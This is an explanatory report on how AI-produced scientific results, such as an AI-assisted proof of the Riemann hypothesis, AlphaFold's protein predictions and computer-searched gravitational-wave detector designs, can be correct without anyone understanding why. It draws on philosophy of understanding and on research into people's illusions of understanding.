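# Loss of human understanding when AI systems make scientific discoveries

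## What it means to understand a scientific result

AI systems now produce scientific and mathematical results that are correct, or that pass every available check, before any person can explain why they hold. People used to discover and understand a result at roughly the same time, because finding it required them to work out reasons for it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what people lose when a discovery comes without that understanding, and researchers are trying several ways to supply it afterwards.

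The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the result had been confirmed by the organisations responsible for Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Yet the mathematician Kevin Buzzard still said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

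### Predicting, knowing and understanding

Tides illustrate the distinction behind Buzzard's remark. A sailor with a tide table can predict next Thursday's high tide in a harbour, usually to within minutes, without knowing what causes tides. A child whose teacher has said that the Moon causes the tides knows something that isn't in the table. This is knowledge by most standards, since the claim is true and the teacher is reliable. But the child probably can't explain why most coasts have two high tides a day when there is only one Moon.

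Someone who understands the tides can explain why most coasts have two high tides a day. The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. Roughly speaking, this stretches the oceans into two bulges, and the turning Earth carries each coast through both. Someone who understands this can also work out that a more distant Moon would mean smaller tides, and that the Sun must raise tides of its own, which add to the Moon's when the two line up at new and full moon.

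Prediction means getting an outcome right in advance. Knowledge means holding a true claim on good grounds, which may be only a trustworthy person's word or a reliable check. Understanding means grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and build on it. Understanding does not guarantee good prediction. Someone who understands tides will time high water in a particular harbour less accurately than a sailor with a tide table, because the shape of the coast and seabed strongly affects the timing and the table is based on measurements that already reflect it. The sailor can use the table without understanding tides, so good prediction is weak evidence of understanding.

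### What philosophers count as understanding

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt gave one of the main accounts of understanding in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and when the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to particular scientists if it has qualities that let them use it. One sign of this is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing the full calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on training and skill, so a theory that baffled one generation can be intelligible to the next.

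Michael Strevens argued in 2013 that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. De Regt disagrees that the explanation must be correct. Newton's theory of gravity is false in its details, yet engineers who use it seem to understand why a satellite stays up, and de Regt counts this as understanding. Philosophers who require a correct explanation have to say that the engineers grasp something approximately right, or something right about a simplified world.

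Neither account includes much detail about what grasping is, and a third group of philosophers explains it in terms of abilities. According to Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016), someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. Hills was arguing against the idea that being told the reason is enough. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a child whose parent says that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child can repeat the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Some philosophers reply that the child merely has less knowledge than the parent, and that understanding is more knowledge of the same kind. This disagreement has little bearing on AI-made results, since both sides agree that the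 child lacks something and would test for it in much the same way.

Mathematics has its own versions of these accounts, and a Boston Review essay on AI and mathematics collects several from the last few years. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris, for instance, hold that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, while Jeremy Avigad ties understanding to the abilities that let someone reason successfully. According to the essay, whether one thinks AI systems understand mathematics may depend on which account one prefers. This seems right, because a machine could have understanding if understanding is a set of abilities. But a machine's understanding would not by itself give people any, and this report is about the loss of human understanding.

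A workable test of whether people understand a result is whether they can explain it, say what would change it, and use it on a new case. Strevens and de Regt both require an explanation. The second part comes from James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, who holds that a good explanation tells us what would have happened had things been different. The third comes from Hills. The test is based on performance because the feeling of having understood is a poor guide, and people can pass it in part because understanding comes in degrees.

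Buzzard's own example illustrates the test. He told Fortune (2026) that understanding an idea means getting it to "fit in your brain", so that you can work the result out again for yourself. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he can reject it without a calculator because two odd numbers cannot have an even product. He can also explain why. Every odd number is one more than an even number, so the factors can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their product is 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is also odd. He knows that the product would be even if either factor were even, and he can tell that the product of a thousand odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. A calculator gives the correct answer, 17,947, but only for that one multiplication.

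Woodward's question needs some adjustment in pure mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false. Mathematicians instead ask which assumptions a theorem depends on and what goes wrong without them.

### Two notions of proof

Knowing that a result is true and understanding why it is true were hardest to tell apart in mathematical proof, because a good proof provided both. *After Math*, a guest post by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, distinguishes a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. They wrote it days after the AI company OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics.

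A proof in the logical sense is a sequence of statements that starts from accepted axioms and reaches the theorem using only accepted rules. Whether a text meets this standard depends only on its form, so a program can check it without understanding the subject. Boston Review illustrates this with an argument that has circulated among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, an AI program solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, so AI will solve mathematics. The argument is invalid even when its terms are replaced with letters, because it has no premise that what holds for one game holds for the others.

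An intelligible proof consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to other experts, connect with what they already know and build on. The proofs found in journals and on blackboards are of this kind, and they often fall short of the logical standard. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that published proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why these proofs still establish their conclusions is that someone could, in principle, expand each one into a complete formal argument.

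For most of history the two notions went together because, as De Toffoli and Duede put it, no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. Ideas were the only practical way to find a long argument, so a long valid proof was also good evidence that somebody understood the result. Mathematicians could require validity and take understanding for granted. Once a machine can find long valid arguments by other means, we can no longer infer from such a proof that somebody understands the result.

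The reverse problem, insight without certainty, is older. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that the American mathematician William Thurston had announced a grand theorem about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces without publishing enough of the proof. They wrote that an insight in that state can become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, could be understood in outline but relied on a very large computer program, and the referees gave up after years of trying to verify it. Hales then led a project of more than a decade to turn it into a formal proof. Formal checking was the right remedy in that case because people lacked certainty.

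People can be certain that a result is true and still lack the ideas behind it. The logician Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that a theorem is only the public summary of its proof, and that mathematicians learn from the methods, constructions and links to other problems inside the proof. He imagined a machine, Pythiagora, that could settle any mathematical question typed into it. Enayat (2026) revives the thought experiment for the present in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav thought such a machine would do mathematics grave harm, because people would stop looking for proofs and so stop having the ideas that the search produces. That may be too gloomy, since mathematicians could go on looking for reasons after the machine had answered. Whether they would do so depends as much on habits and rewards as on logic.

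### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued before about what it means to understand a result, over a proof that relied on a computer too simple for anyone to call intelligent. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The plan of the proof is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand local arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that any map that contains it and needs five colours could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five. That contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. Checking the arrangements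 took about 1,200 hours of computing time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could check the computer proof of the four-color theorem from beginning to end. One could run the program again, as Enayat notes, but no individual could realistically read through the cases. Believing the theorem therefore required some trust in a machine, much as believing a measurement requires a physicist to trust the instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the result changed the meaning of the word "proof". The British mathematician Frank Bonsall, quoted in Boston Review, objected for a different reason. He thought the essential element of a proof was "our own personal understanding", which nobody could have while part of the argument was hidden inside a computer.

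These objections sound alike but have different answers. Tymoczko worried about the grounds for knowledge, which better checking can strengthen. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, which left very little room for doubt about its correctness. But this did not answer Bonsall's complaint. A mathematician could now be surer than ever that four colours suffice, and could explain the overall plan, but still could not say why all those arrangements were reducible, except that the computer had checked them.

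Thurston thought Bonsall's kind of complaint was the one that mattered. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, he interpreted the four-colour controversy as having little to do with doubt about the theorem and more to do with people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners who have a computer print the first ten thousand primes and then realise that they didn't want a list of answers.

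Thurston's strongest evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". The theorems were correct, but he had written them up too densely for most people to follow, and he came to think that he had given the field results when it needed his way of thinking. On his next large project he put his effort into teaching that way of thinking and gave less to writing out the proofs, and this was the work that Jaffe and Quinn criticised. This is one man's account of one field, but it suggests that correct results can discourage research when they come faster than people can absorb them, even when the author is human and willing to answer questions.

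### Relying on other people's understanding

One objection is that individual scientists have never understood most of what they use. The philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this in 1985 with a physics paper that had 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. Particle physics experiments now have thousands of authors. In mathematics, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 journal pages by many authors. Researchers cite the result without having read more than a fraction of the proof.

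Mathematicians had a privilege that other scientists lacked, because anyone could, in principle, check a proof alone, without taking another person's word. De Toffoli and Duede stress this possibility, though they grant that mathematicians trust one another for tools from outside their own specialities. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, says mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer. They are much less used to depending on an instrument than astronomers are, which may be part of why some react so strongly. Cutts quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before the Riemann result that he would not count a huge Lean proof of it as a proof.

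When people rely on expert knowledge they don't understand, they can ordinarily trace it back to somebody who does. A biologist who applies a statistical method without knowing why it works can ask a statistician, who can explain when the method breaks down, adapt it to an awkward data set, and notice if the biologist has misused it. No single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups in detail, but each part had an author who could explain it. Scientific understanding has long been spread over a community, and in most cases that was good enough.

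When a machine produces a result, there may be no colleague who understands it. Scientists may have only a program that confirms each step without identifying which steps matter, or a model whose predictions come true for reasons nobody has worked out. Even the person who announces the result may be of limited help in explaining it. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other people can work out an explanation later, and within days of Alpöge's announcement several had started writing readable accounts of the proof, most of them using AI for much of the drafting.

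## How AI produces results without explanations

An AI system can produce a correct but unexplained result by learning to predict outcomes from past data, by searching through possible designs for one that scores well, or by building an argument so long that nobody can understand it as a whole. The explanation is lost at a different stage in each case, so people need different methods to recover it.

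### Prediction

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up on itself, and its shape largely determines what it does. The second version, AlphaFold2, is a neural network that takes in a protein's amino acid sequence together with similar sequences from other organisms. These help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve. In training, a program ran the network on proteins of known shape and repeatedly adjusted the network's 93 million parameters to reduce the errors. Given a new sequence, the trained network returns a position for each atom and a confidence score for each part of the chain.

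AlphaFold2 predicts protein shapes very accurately. In 2020 it dominated CASP, a contest in which groups predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet released. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that AlphaFold2 had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind has since made more than 200 million predictions and broken up the team. Moult still counts a "whole string" of related problems as open, such as how proteins switch between shapes as they work.

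AlphaFold did not give anyone a theory of protein folding. Engineers can print out all 93 million of its parameters, but nobody can identify the forces or stages of folding from them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also points out that AlphaFold does not derive its predictions from any compact theory. Biologists know what such a theory might look like because they have one for RNA, another chain molecule found in cells. RNA's building blocks pair up by simple rules, so biologists can work out the small local structures first and then how they pack together. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach fails for proteins because the stability of a local piece depends heavily on what surrounds it in the finished shape.

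Bustamante and colleagues divide the protein-folding problem into how the sequence encodes folding, what the mechanism is, and whether the final shape can be predicted. AlphaFold has largely answered the last question but explains little about the other two. A chain that tried shapes at random would take longer than the age of the universe to find the right one, yet most proteins fold within seconds. In the "funnel" theory, a chain can start folding almost anywhere and follow any of a huge number of routes, with its energy falling along each one. In the rival "foldon" theory, units of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold in a fixed order. Experiments on the protein cytochrome c found the same intermediate stages in the same order every time, which favours foldons, but researchers have studied only a few proteins this way. Both theories end with the same folded shape, so even 200 million predicted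 shapes do little to decide between them.

The route a protein takes as it folds matters for medicine. Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* that a correct prediction of a protein's normal shape does not reveal whether the protein will reach that shape in a living cell or misfold into the kind of form associated with Alzheimer's disease. Newer models predict a range of shapes for each protein, but Griffié and colleagues think the accuracy of these predictions is still hard to assess.

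In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) examined whether AlphaFold's success depends on physics. They altered the sequences of 200 proteins and ran them through AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold2. The predicted shapes stayed the same with up to 40% of the amino acids changed, even when the researchers chose changes that should destabilise the protein. Most tellingly, AlphaFold 3 also missed the changes in proteins that experiments have shown to take a different shape after such mutations. People who understand a result can say what would change it, and AlphaFold 3 seems to be a poor guide to that. AlphaFold's parameters may still contain more information about folding than its ordinary predictions reveal. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational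 landscapes*, Mehta (2026) weakened AlphaFold2's parameters step by step, and the contacts inside one small protein broke in the order that folding experiments had established.

### Search against a score

A search starts from a goal and a way of measuring success. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used one to design instruments that detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from colliding black holes and other violent events. LIGO, the observatory that first detected these waves, splits a laser beam between two 4-kilometre arms and recombines the light to reveal tiny changes in the arms' length. On its project web page *Generative Optical Design*, Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that physicists have explored only about ten fundamentally different layouts in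 60 years.

The three physicists gave the search a template, a simulator and a score. The template is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors, and the largest version has 463 adjustable numbers, such as distances, masses and laser power. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so a program can turn one layout into another through small adjustments. The simulator calculates how sensitive each detector would be. The score rises with sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies and falls when the laser power would damage the equipment. A program called Urania ran a thousand optimisations in parallel, kept changes that raised the score, and removed components that didn't affect it. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

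The physicists used LIGO Voyager, a next-generation design, as the human baseline and tuned more than 50 of its settings separately for each target. A machine design could therefore outperform the baseline only by having a better layout. The paper reports 50 designs that did so, although its counts for the separate targets add up to 59, the number shown in its summary chart. The largest gain in sensitivity for each target ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times. All these figures come from simulation.

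Urania keeps a mirror in a design because the score falls without it, but its output doesn't explain what the mirror does. The physicists examined several of the best designs and explained three in detail, about one in twenty of the winners. In the design for detecting supernovae, they found a pair of 10-gram mirrors light enough for the laser beam to move. The moving mirrors and the light together act like a spring, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly. To isolate this effect, the physicists made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulator, so that light could no longer move them, and compared the results. The comparison showed what the mirrors' movement contributed, and the physicists recognised the arrangement as a generalisation of a known technique.

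The physicists sometimes had to make a design worse to explain it. They simplified the detector for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers until they could understand it, which halved its sensitivity. It would be reasonable to build the more sensitive version anyway, but nobody would fully know why it was better.

A design can also score well because the scoring is flawed. When the simulator tested fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania tended to return useless detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies tested. The main search also left out noise from heat in the mirror coatings. This noise turned out to be unacceptable in the simplified designs, so the physicists had to optimise them again with longer minimum distances between mirrors. People who know why a design works are more likely to notice such problems before anyone pays for the instrument.

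Krenn has said that in such an era "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done" (quoted by SciTechDaily). That task is likely to grow. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) replaces most runs of the slow simulator with a fast neural network, and finds better designs within hours than the older optimiser reached in five days. The method does not make those designs any quicker to explain.

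### Long reasoning

AI agents that write proofs give a reason for every step. They start from a statement and a body of accepted results, try many approaches, prove intermediate claims and combine them. The finished proof can be very long, as with OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. A reader may be able to follow any line and still not see why the theorem holds, as happened with the Riemann proof.

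Machine-made proofs are hard to understand partly because they are long, but they may also have an unfamiliar structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that derives 465 propositions from a few assumptions. AI models proved all 465 again in five complete runs, three with Claude Opus 4.6 and one each with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For each proposition, an agent saw only the statement and the definitions, assumptions and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite. The paper then compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's standard English edition.

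Li and colleagues measure the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of citations they share by the number of different citations in the two combined. If two proofs cite four results each and have three in common, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The average was about 0.68 between AI runs and about 0.37 between AI and human proofs. The 0.68 is less impressive than it looks because it compares three runs of the same model, which would be expected to be similar. Li and colleagues also report that different models resemble one another more than they resemble Heath, which is better evidence for a common AI style.

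The researchers call this style "building from the ground up". About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs are to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. For one proposition about ratios, Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works from the definition of proportion and shares no citations with Euclid's. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

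AI proofs differ from human proofs more often as the mathematics gets harder. Li and colleagues classed 27% of the Opus proofs as taking a different path from Euclid's, rather than the same path in more or less detail. That share rose from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern and took a different path on 161 propositions. Fable 5.1 did so on only 34, too few to show a clear trend. A stronger model's proofs therefore don't necessarily differ more from human ones.

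This suggests one way explanations get lost. A mathematician who cites a theorem is using an idea that readers already know by name, whereas readers of a proof built from definitions have to reassemble the idea themselves. But the study measured citations, and nobody tested whether readers found the AI proofs harder to understand. The proofs were also short, averaging between 375 and 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for the human ones. Heath's edition was the only human baseline, so the figures can't show how much two human mathematicians would differ from each other. The study makes it plausible that unfamiliar structure adds to the difficulty of a 166-page proof, but it doesn't establish that.

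### Opacity of the system, the process and the product

When people call these results opaque, they can mean that the system, the process or the product is hard to understand. A system is opaque when nobody can follow what it computes, even if they can inspect every parameter. A process is opaque when nobody can follow how the system or the result came about. A product is opaque when people can examine the finished design or proof but still can't see why it works.

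*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a neural network is well understood, since students in a first course often program it themselves. But nobody can interpret the network that training produces.

| | System | Process | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Opaque: nobody can read a theory of folding off the parameters | Clear: training follows a standard procedure | Clear as a shape, but with no reason attached |
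| Detector search | Clear: an ordinary optimiser and a physics simulator | Clear rules, but too many steps to retrace | Opaque until physicists simplify it |
| Long proofs | Opaque: a large language model | Partly clear: agents can leave records, often too long to read | Clear line by line, opaque as a whole |

Where researchers have to look for an explanation depends on whether the AI system or its output is hard to understand. Studying the inside of AlphaFold might reveal something about proteins. Urania is only an optimiser, so its inner workings would reveal nothing about detectors, and physicists have to study the design itself. With a long proof, even a complete account of the language model's computations would probably not show mathematicians why the theorem is true, so they have to look for the ideas in the text of the proof.

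### Does opacity matter if people can check the result?

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that an opaque model does no harm when it only suggests a claim that scientists then justify by other means. He relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how people come up with an idea and how they show that it is right. If experiments support a chemist's hypothesis, it doesn't matter that the idea came from a dream. On Duede's view, opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the model's output as the finding, because the reasons for it are then hidden in the network.

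One example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the link probably existed. The researchers identified the three geometric quantities that mattered most to the predictions and used them to make a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they corrected the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof does not mention the network and would be valid even if all the network's predictions had been wrong.

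Duede's other example is a neural network that forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the existing theory did. It scored 0.85, against 0.58 for the theory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Geophysicists then looked for known physical quantities that matched the network's forecasts, and found three that accounted for almost all the variation in them. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. The opaque model led people to a better explanation than they had before.

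The detector search mostly fits this argument. It doesn't matter how Urania found a layout if physicists can show that the layout works. Their check has to be independent, because running the same simulator again would repeat any mistake in it. The physicists calculated heat noise separately and found a fault.

Duede gives protein folding as a case where opacity does matter, because people use the predicted shape as the finding. Opacity isn't a problem for a laboratory that treats AlphaFold's prediction as a guess and then measures the protein. But many biologists will never measure the protein and depend instead on AlphaFold's track record. Duede thinks a track record typically falls short of what most sciences require. That seems too strict, since blind tests on unreleased structures are strong evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy on similar proteins, and scientists have often trusted an instrument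 before they could explain it. The track record is much weaker evidence for heavily mutated proteins, where Feldman and colleagues found the failures.

A machine-made proof is itself the justification for believing a theorem. If a separate program confirms every step, people have good reason to believe the theorem even though the language model that wrote the proof is opaque. Duede is right about this, but the argument concerns only justification. It doesn't address whether anyone understands the theorem, which is what Duede and Silvia De Toffoli complained about four years later in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

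### Is the missing link to the world the real obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can use a model to understand something even if they can't follow how the model works. In Sullivan's view, "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence that the patterns in the model match what happens in the world, is what prevents understanding.

She begins with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling ran on a checkerboard in the 1970s. He set out two kinds of coin and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated, even though his rule required only a modest share of similar neighbours. Knowing how somebody programmed the simulation adds nothing to what we can learn from it about cities. At first the model showed only how segregation could arise. It began to explain real segregation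 when researchers found some evidence that people do move for this kind of reason.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and doctors can learn from it because they already have good evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but its predictions depend partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it offers leads to follow up more than explanations. The last predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although its predictions were partly based on grooming and photographic conventions. Because the three networks differ in how much understanding they provide, Sullivan concludes that opacity is not the main obstacle.

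Sullivan makes an exception for a model when people know only its inputs and outputs. In the later *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) also accepts that people need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions the whole framework and prefers to treat these networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its mechanism. AlphaFold fits this description well.

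AlphaFold is a difficult case for Sullivan because the link between its predicted shapes and real ones is about as strong as such links get, yet biologists still don't understand how proteins fold. She could fairly reply that the evidence links the model only to the final shape, and that a model of folding would need evidence about folding. But this reply partly weakens her position. To find out whether the network's internal steps correspond to anything a real protein does, somebody has to examine those steps, as Mehta tried to do, so people can't establish that link without making the network less opaque.

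The detectors support the same conclusion. The physicists came to understand three designs by removing parts until what remained was simple enough to follow. They used no new evidence about the world, so the obstacle in this case was complexity. However, Sullivan was writing about models of natural and social phenomena, and might not extend her claim to an invented instrument.

She leaves the case of mathematics open, saying that explanations of mathematical dependences may need something other than empirical evidence. A checked proof doesn't need an experiment to connect a model to the world, so link uncertainty can't be what keeps readers from understanding it.

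## The illusions-of-understanding argument and the evidence for it

In the *Nature* essay *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. This worries them more than scientists who know they don't understand a result, since those scientists can look for an explanation. They also think the tools can narrow research without scientists noticing, so that science enters a phase "in which we produce more but understand less".

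An illusion of understanding is a mistake people make about how much they understand, whereas opacity is a property of the system. A biologist who uses AlphaFold and admits that it doesn't explain folding is using an opaque system without any illusion. People can also have an illusion about how a bicycle works, even though all its parts are visible.

### Four roles for AI in research

Messeri and Crockett read recent publications about how AI might improve research, around 100 of them according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. They sorted the hopes they found into four roles for AI, which roughly follow the stages of a research project.

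An Oracle helps scientists plan a study by summarising more papers than anyone could read and suggesting hypotheses. A Surrogate supplies data that would be slow or expensive to collect. For example, some researchers have proposed giving questionnaires to a language model instead of human volunteers, partly because it can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. A Quant analyses data sets that are too large or complicated for people, such as when biologists use AI to label the functions of proteins. An Arbiter judges finished work, such as by screening manuscripts for a journal or predicting which published findings other laboratories could reproduce.

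Using AI in one role creates demand for it in the others. Surrogates produce data sets so large that scientists need Quants to analyse them. Both help laboratories publish more, so there is more for Oracles to summarise and Arbiters to judge, and human reviewers already struggle to keep up.

In all four roles, AI is meant to make up for human limits such as bias and lack of time. Messeri and Crockett think this makes scientists likely to trust the tools too much. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, required careful reasoning, were difficult, or came with a heavy workload. Research often has all these features. People also tend to find simple and numerical explanations satisfying, and AI tools are good at supplying them, but people can find an explanation satisfying without really understanding the subject.

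They think better AI would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because people will trust a tool more if it seems more like a capable colleague.

### Three illusions

Scientists have an illusion of explanatory depth when they think they understand something in more detail than they do. In Messeri and Crockett's example, a scientist uses a Quant to predict a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and concludes that they understand it. But the most accurate model may have little to do with the process that produced the data. A biologist would make this mistake if they took AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape as an account of how the protein folds.

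The illusion of exploratory breadth is the mistaken belief that scientists are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can help with. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who use AI to favour questions they can turn into numbers and predictions. Similarly, when social scientists began running more of their studies online, they came to rely more on asking people about their behaviour and less on observing it, because a questionnaire is easy to put on a website. Messeri and Crockett call this narrowing of research a "monoculture of knowing", by analogy with growing a single crop, which is efficient but leaves a farm more vulnerable to disease.

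The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everybody's. A psychologist who replaces volunteers with a language model may assume its answers represent people in general, when they reflect the text in its training data and the choices of its developers. If AI takes over work that many different people used to do, science loses the variety of their backgrounds and ways of thinking. Messeri and Crockett call the result a "monoculture of knowers".

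### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People often mistake other people's understanding for their own, and they make the same mistake with machines (psychological).
2. People are especially ready to trust AI with work like scientific research (psychological).
3. Methods that are cheap, fast or prestigious spread, and the methods scientists have available shape the questions they ask (sociological).
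4. Science makes fewer mistakes and has more new ideas when scientists differ in their methods and backgrounds (sociological).
5. AI-assisted research will come to dominate many fields, because it promises more output and less bias (prediction).
6. Scientists will often fail to notice what AI leaves out, because they will take the questions it can handle for all the questions there are, and its point of view for a neutral one (prediction).

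Therefore, science may produce more results while scientists understand less and overestimate how much they understand.

Messeri and Crockett present their conclusion as a risk and don't oppose using AI in research. They think the risk may be low when scientists use AI for routine emails or for code they could have written themselves. But they think monocultures remain a danger even if everyone uses AI well, because AI-assisted methods can still crowd out others.

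The argument combines two claims, that AI narrows the range of research and that it leads individual scientists to think they understand more than they do. Either could be true without the other. The claim that narrower research reduces understanding also needs support, because a field that studied fewer topics more thoroughly might understand those topics better.

### Overestimating understanding without AI

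The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to write a detailed explanation of how each one worked. When the participants rated themselves again, their ratings fell. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who ask AI for personal advice, describes the participants' confidence as collapsing once they had to explain. The illusion was stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. One likely reason is that people find out immediately whether they can name a country's capital, but can mistake a mental picture of a zip's teeth and slider for an explanation.

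Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found in 2016 that people also borrow understanding from experts. People who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. The most famous AI results are unusual in this respect. When Kevin Buzzard said that mathematicians didn't yet know why the newly proved Riemann hypothesis was true, he was telling the public that there was no expert understanding to borrow. People might still borrow understanding from the AI system if they assume it understands its own proof.

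Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil tested whether a tool could produce the same effect. In the basic version of their 2015 experiments, one group looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while another worked without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects without looking anything up. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even in a version where the search engine returned nothing useful. The researchers concluded that people had confused having access to information with having it in their heads.

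One objection is that these illusions arise without AI. Messeri and Crockett accept that they are older than AI and common in groups that share knowledge. Their case therefore depends on whether AI makes the illusions worse than textbooks, colleagues and search engines already do. The search experiments make that plausible, because they compared people who had used a tool with people who had not. Rozenblit and Keil's results show only that such an illusion exists.

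### Does using a language model inflate self-assessment?

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They averaged about 13 correct answers, roughly three more than a comparable group that an earlier study had tested without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four. In a second experiment with 452 people, the researchers recruited their own comparison group, paid participants extra for judging their scores accurately, and found the same pattern.

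According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants asked ChatGPT only once per question, and many pasted the question in and accepted the answer. People who knew more about AI were more confident about their scores but judged them less accurately. This is evidence against the idea that scientists will avoid the illusion by learning how AI works.

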